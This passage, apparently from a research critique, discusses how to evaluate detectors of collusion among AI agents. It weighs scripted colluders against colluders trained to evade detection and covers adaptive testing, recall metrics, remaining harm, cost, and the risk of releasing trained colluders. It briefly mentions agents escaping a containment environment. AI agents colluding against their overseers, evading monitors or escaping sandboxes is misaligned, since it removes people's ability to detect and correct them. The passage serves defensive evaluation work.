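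The planned test also covers only part of the problem, because it would measure how well scripted colluders can adapt. The experimenters decide which agents collude, and a search procedure rewrites the agents' instructions while their weights stay fixed. Ghanem acknowledges that instructed collusion may be easier to detect and recommends adding at least one condition where reward produces the collusion. The plan calls for at least 30 repetitions per result, but 30 repetitions would have about a one-in-five chance of missing a type of coalition that forms in 5% of runs.

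The plan sets the threshold on non-colluding cases that match the colluding ones and reports recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%. Both practices are worth adopting unchanged. The curve should also show recall at those rates alongside AUROC.

The curve should also show how much harm the colluders still do. Suppose unadapted sellers capture 80% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, and the detector catches 90% of them. After adapting, the sellers capture 30%, and the detector catches 40%. If an alarm stops the collusion immediately, the average gain rises from $80 \times 0.1 = 8$ to $30 \times 0.6 = 18$ percentage points. If alarms come too late to prevent any of it, the average gain falls from 80 to 30 points. The same drop in recall can therefore come with more or less harm, depending on how quickly the overseer can act.

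Colluders may learn a better disguise in one adaptation run than in another, so testers should train several teams against the detector and report the worst result beside the typical one. The worst result matters because a disguise that works can spread if agents copy one another or share a model. The detector's designers shouldn't be the only people to run these tests, because most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had passed their own designers' adaptive tests.

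### When no coalition forms

Learners may not collude even when given every opportunity. The tester then can't measure recall, but can estimate an upper bound on how often coalitions form. If 300 runs produce none, the rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. An operator that runs 100,000 similar teams could still have as many as 1,000 coalitions, so it may still need a detector.

The tester can then move to a setting where learners collude more readily, such as a repeated pricing market, or change the reward until coalitions appear. The resulting coalition rate would not show how often coalitions form in ordinary use, because the tester chose the conditions to raise it, but the detector's recall on those coalitions would still be informative. The tester can also start with agents instructed to collude, remove the instruction and continue training on reward alone. Because these agents'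 collusion was originally scripted, the report should list their results separately.

### Cost and the danger of trained colluders

Training hundreds of teams of large language models could cost more than most research groups can afford, but the cost depends heavily on the learner. Pricing algorithms need so little compute that Carissimo and colleagues could run millions of simulations. Language-model agents can also learn from feedback kept in their context, as in *PROVE*, without changes to their weights. This costs much less, but the results may not carry over to agents whose weights have changed, especially for detectors that read activations.

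Testers can use the same collection of learned colluders on many detectors in the early stages, which lowers the cost per detector. The adaptive stage costs more because each detector needs colluders trained against it, so testers can save money by running it only on detectors that pass the earlier stages.

Colluders trained to avoid detection could also be dangerous if other people obtained them. This is a concern for a team of capable language models with tools, though hardly for a table of prices for an invented market. Ghanem proposes publishing the detector and the benchmark but sharing the most effective evasion strategies only with vetted researchers.

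However, secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to release their code and trained models, and Tramèr and colleagues could examine thirteen defences partly because the code for each was public or available on request. A possible compromise is for one trusted organisation to hold the colluders and run other people's detectors on them. It could publish the honest runs, the labelling rules and the scores, but not the colluding models. The training also needs strict isolation, since the agents in the July incident at OpenAI got out of an environment meant to contain them.

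### Why scripted tests should stay

Carlini and colleagues call success against attacks that ignore the defence "necessary but not sufficient". Much the same is true of a collusion detector's success against scripted colluders. Anyone who can write a prompt can create them, so an overseer has to expect some. A general-purpose detector that misses them isn't ready for use, however well it does on learned collusion. A narrower tool, such as a price audit, could reasonably skip tests on committees of language models.

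Scripted agents can also form coalitions that learners might reach only rarely, such as bidders that always submit an even number of high bids, rings in which each agent favours only the next, and coalitions that include nearly every agent. Because the tester knows the members and the rule, any failure by the detector is easy to trace.

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend testing a defence against both fixed and adaptive attacks and measuring the gap between the results. For a collusion detector, 95% recall on scripted colluders and 90% on adaptive ones would suggest that the scripted test, which is easier to run, gives a reasonable estimate of performance against colluders that learn. If recall on the adaptive colluders were 20%, the scripted result would mostly show that the detector recognises those particular scripts.
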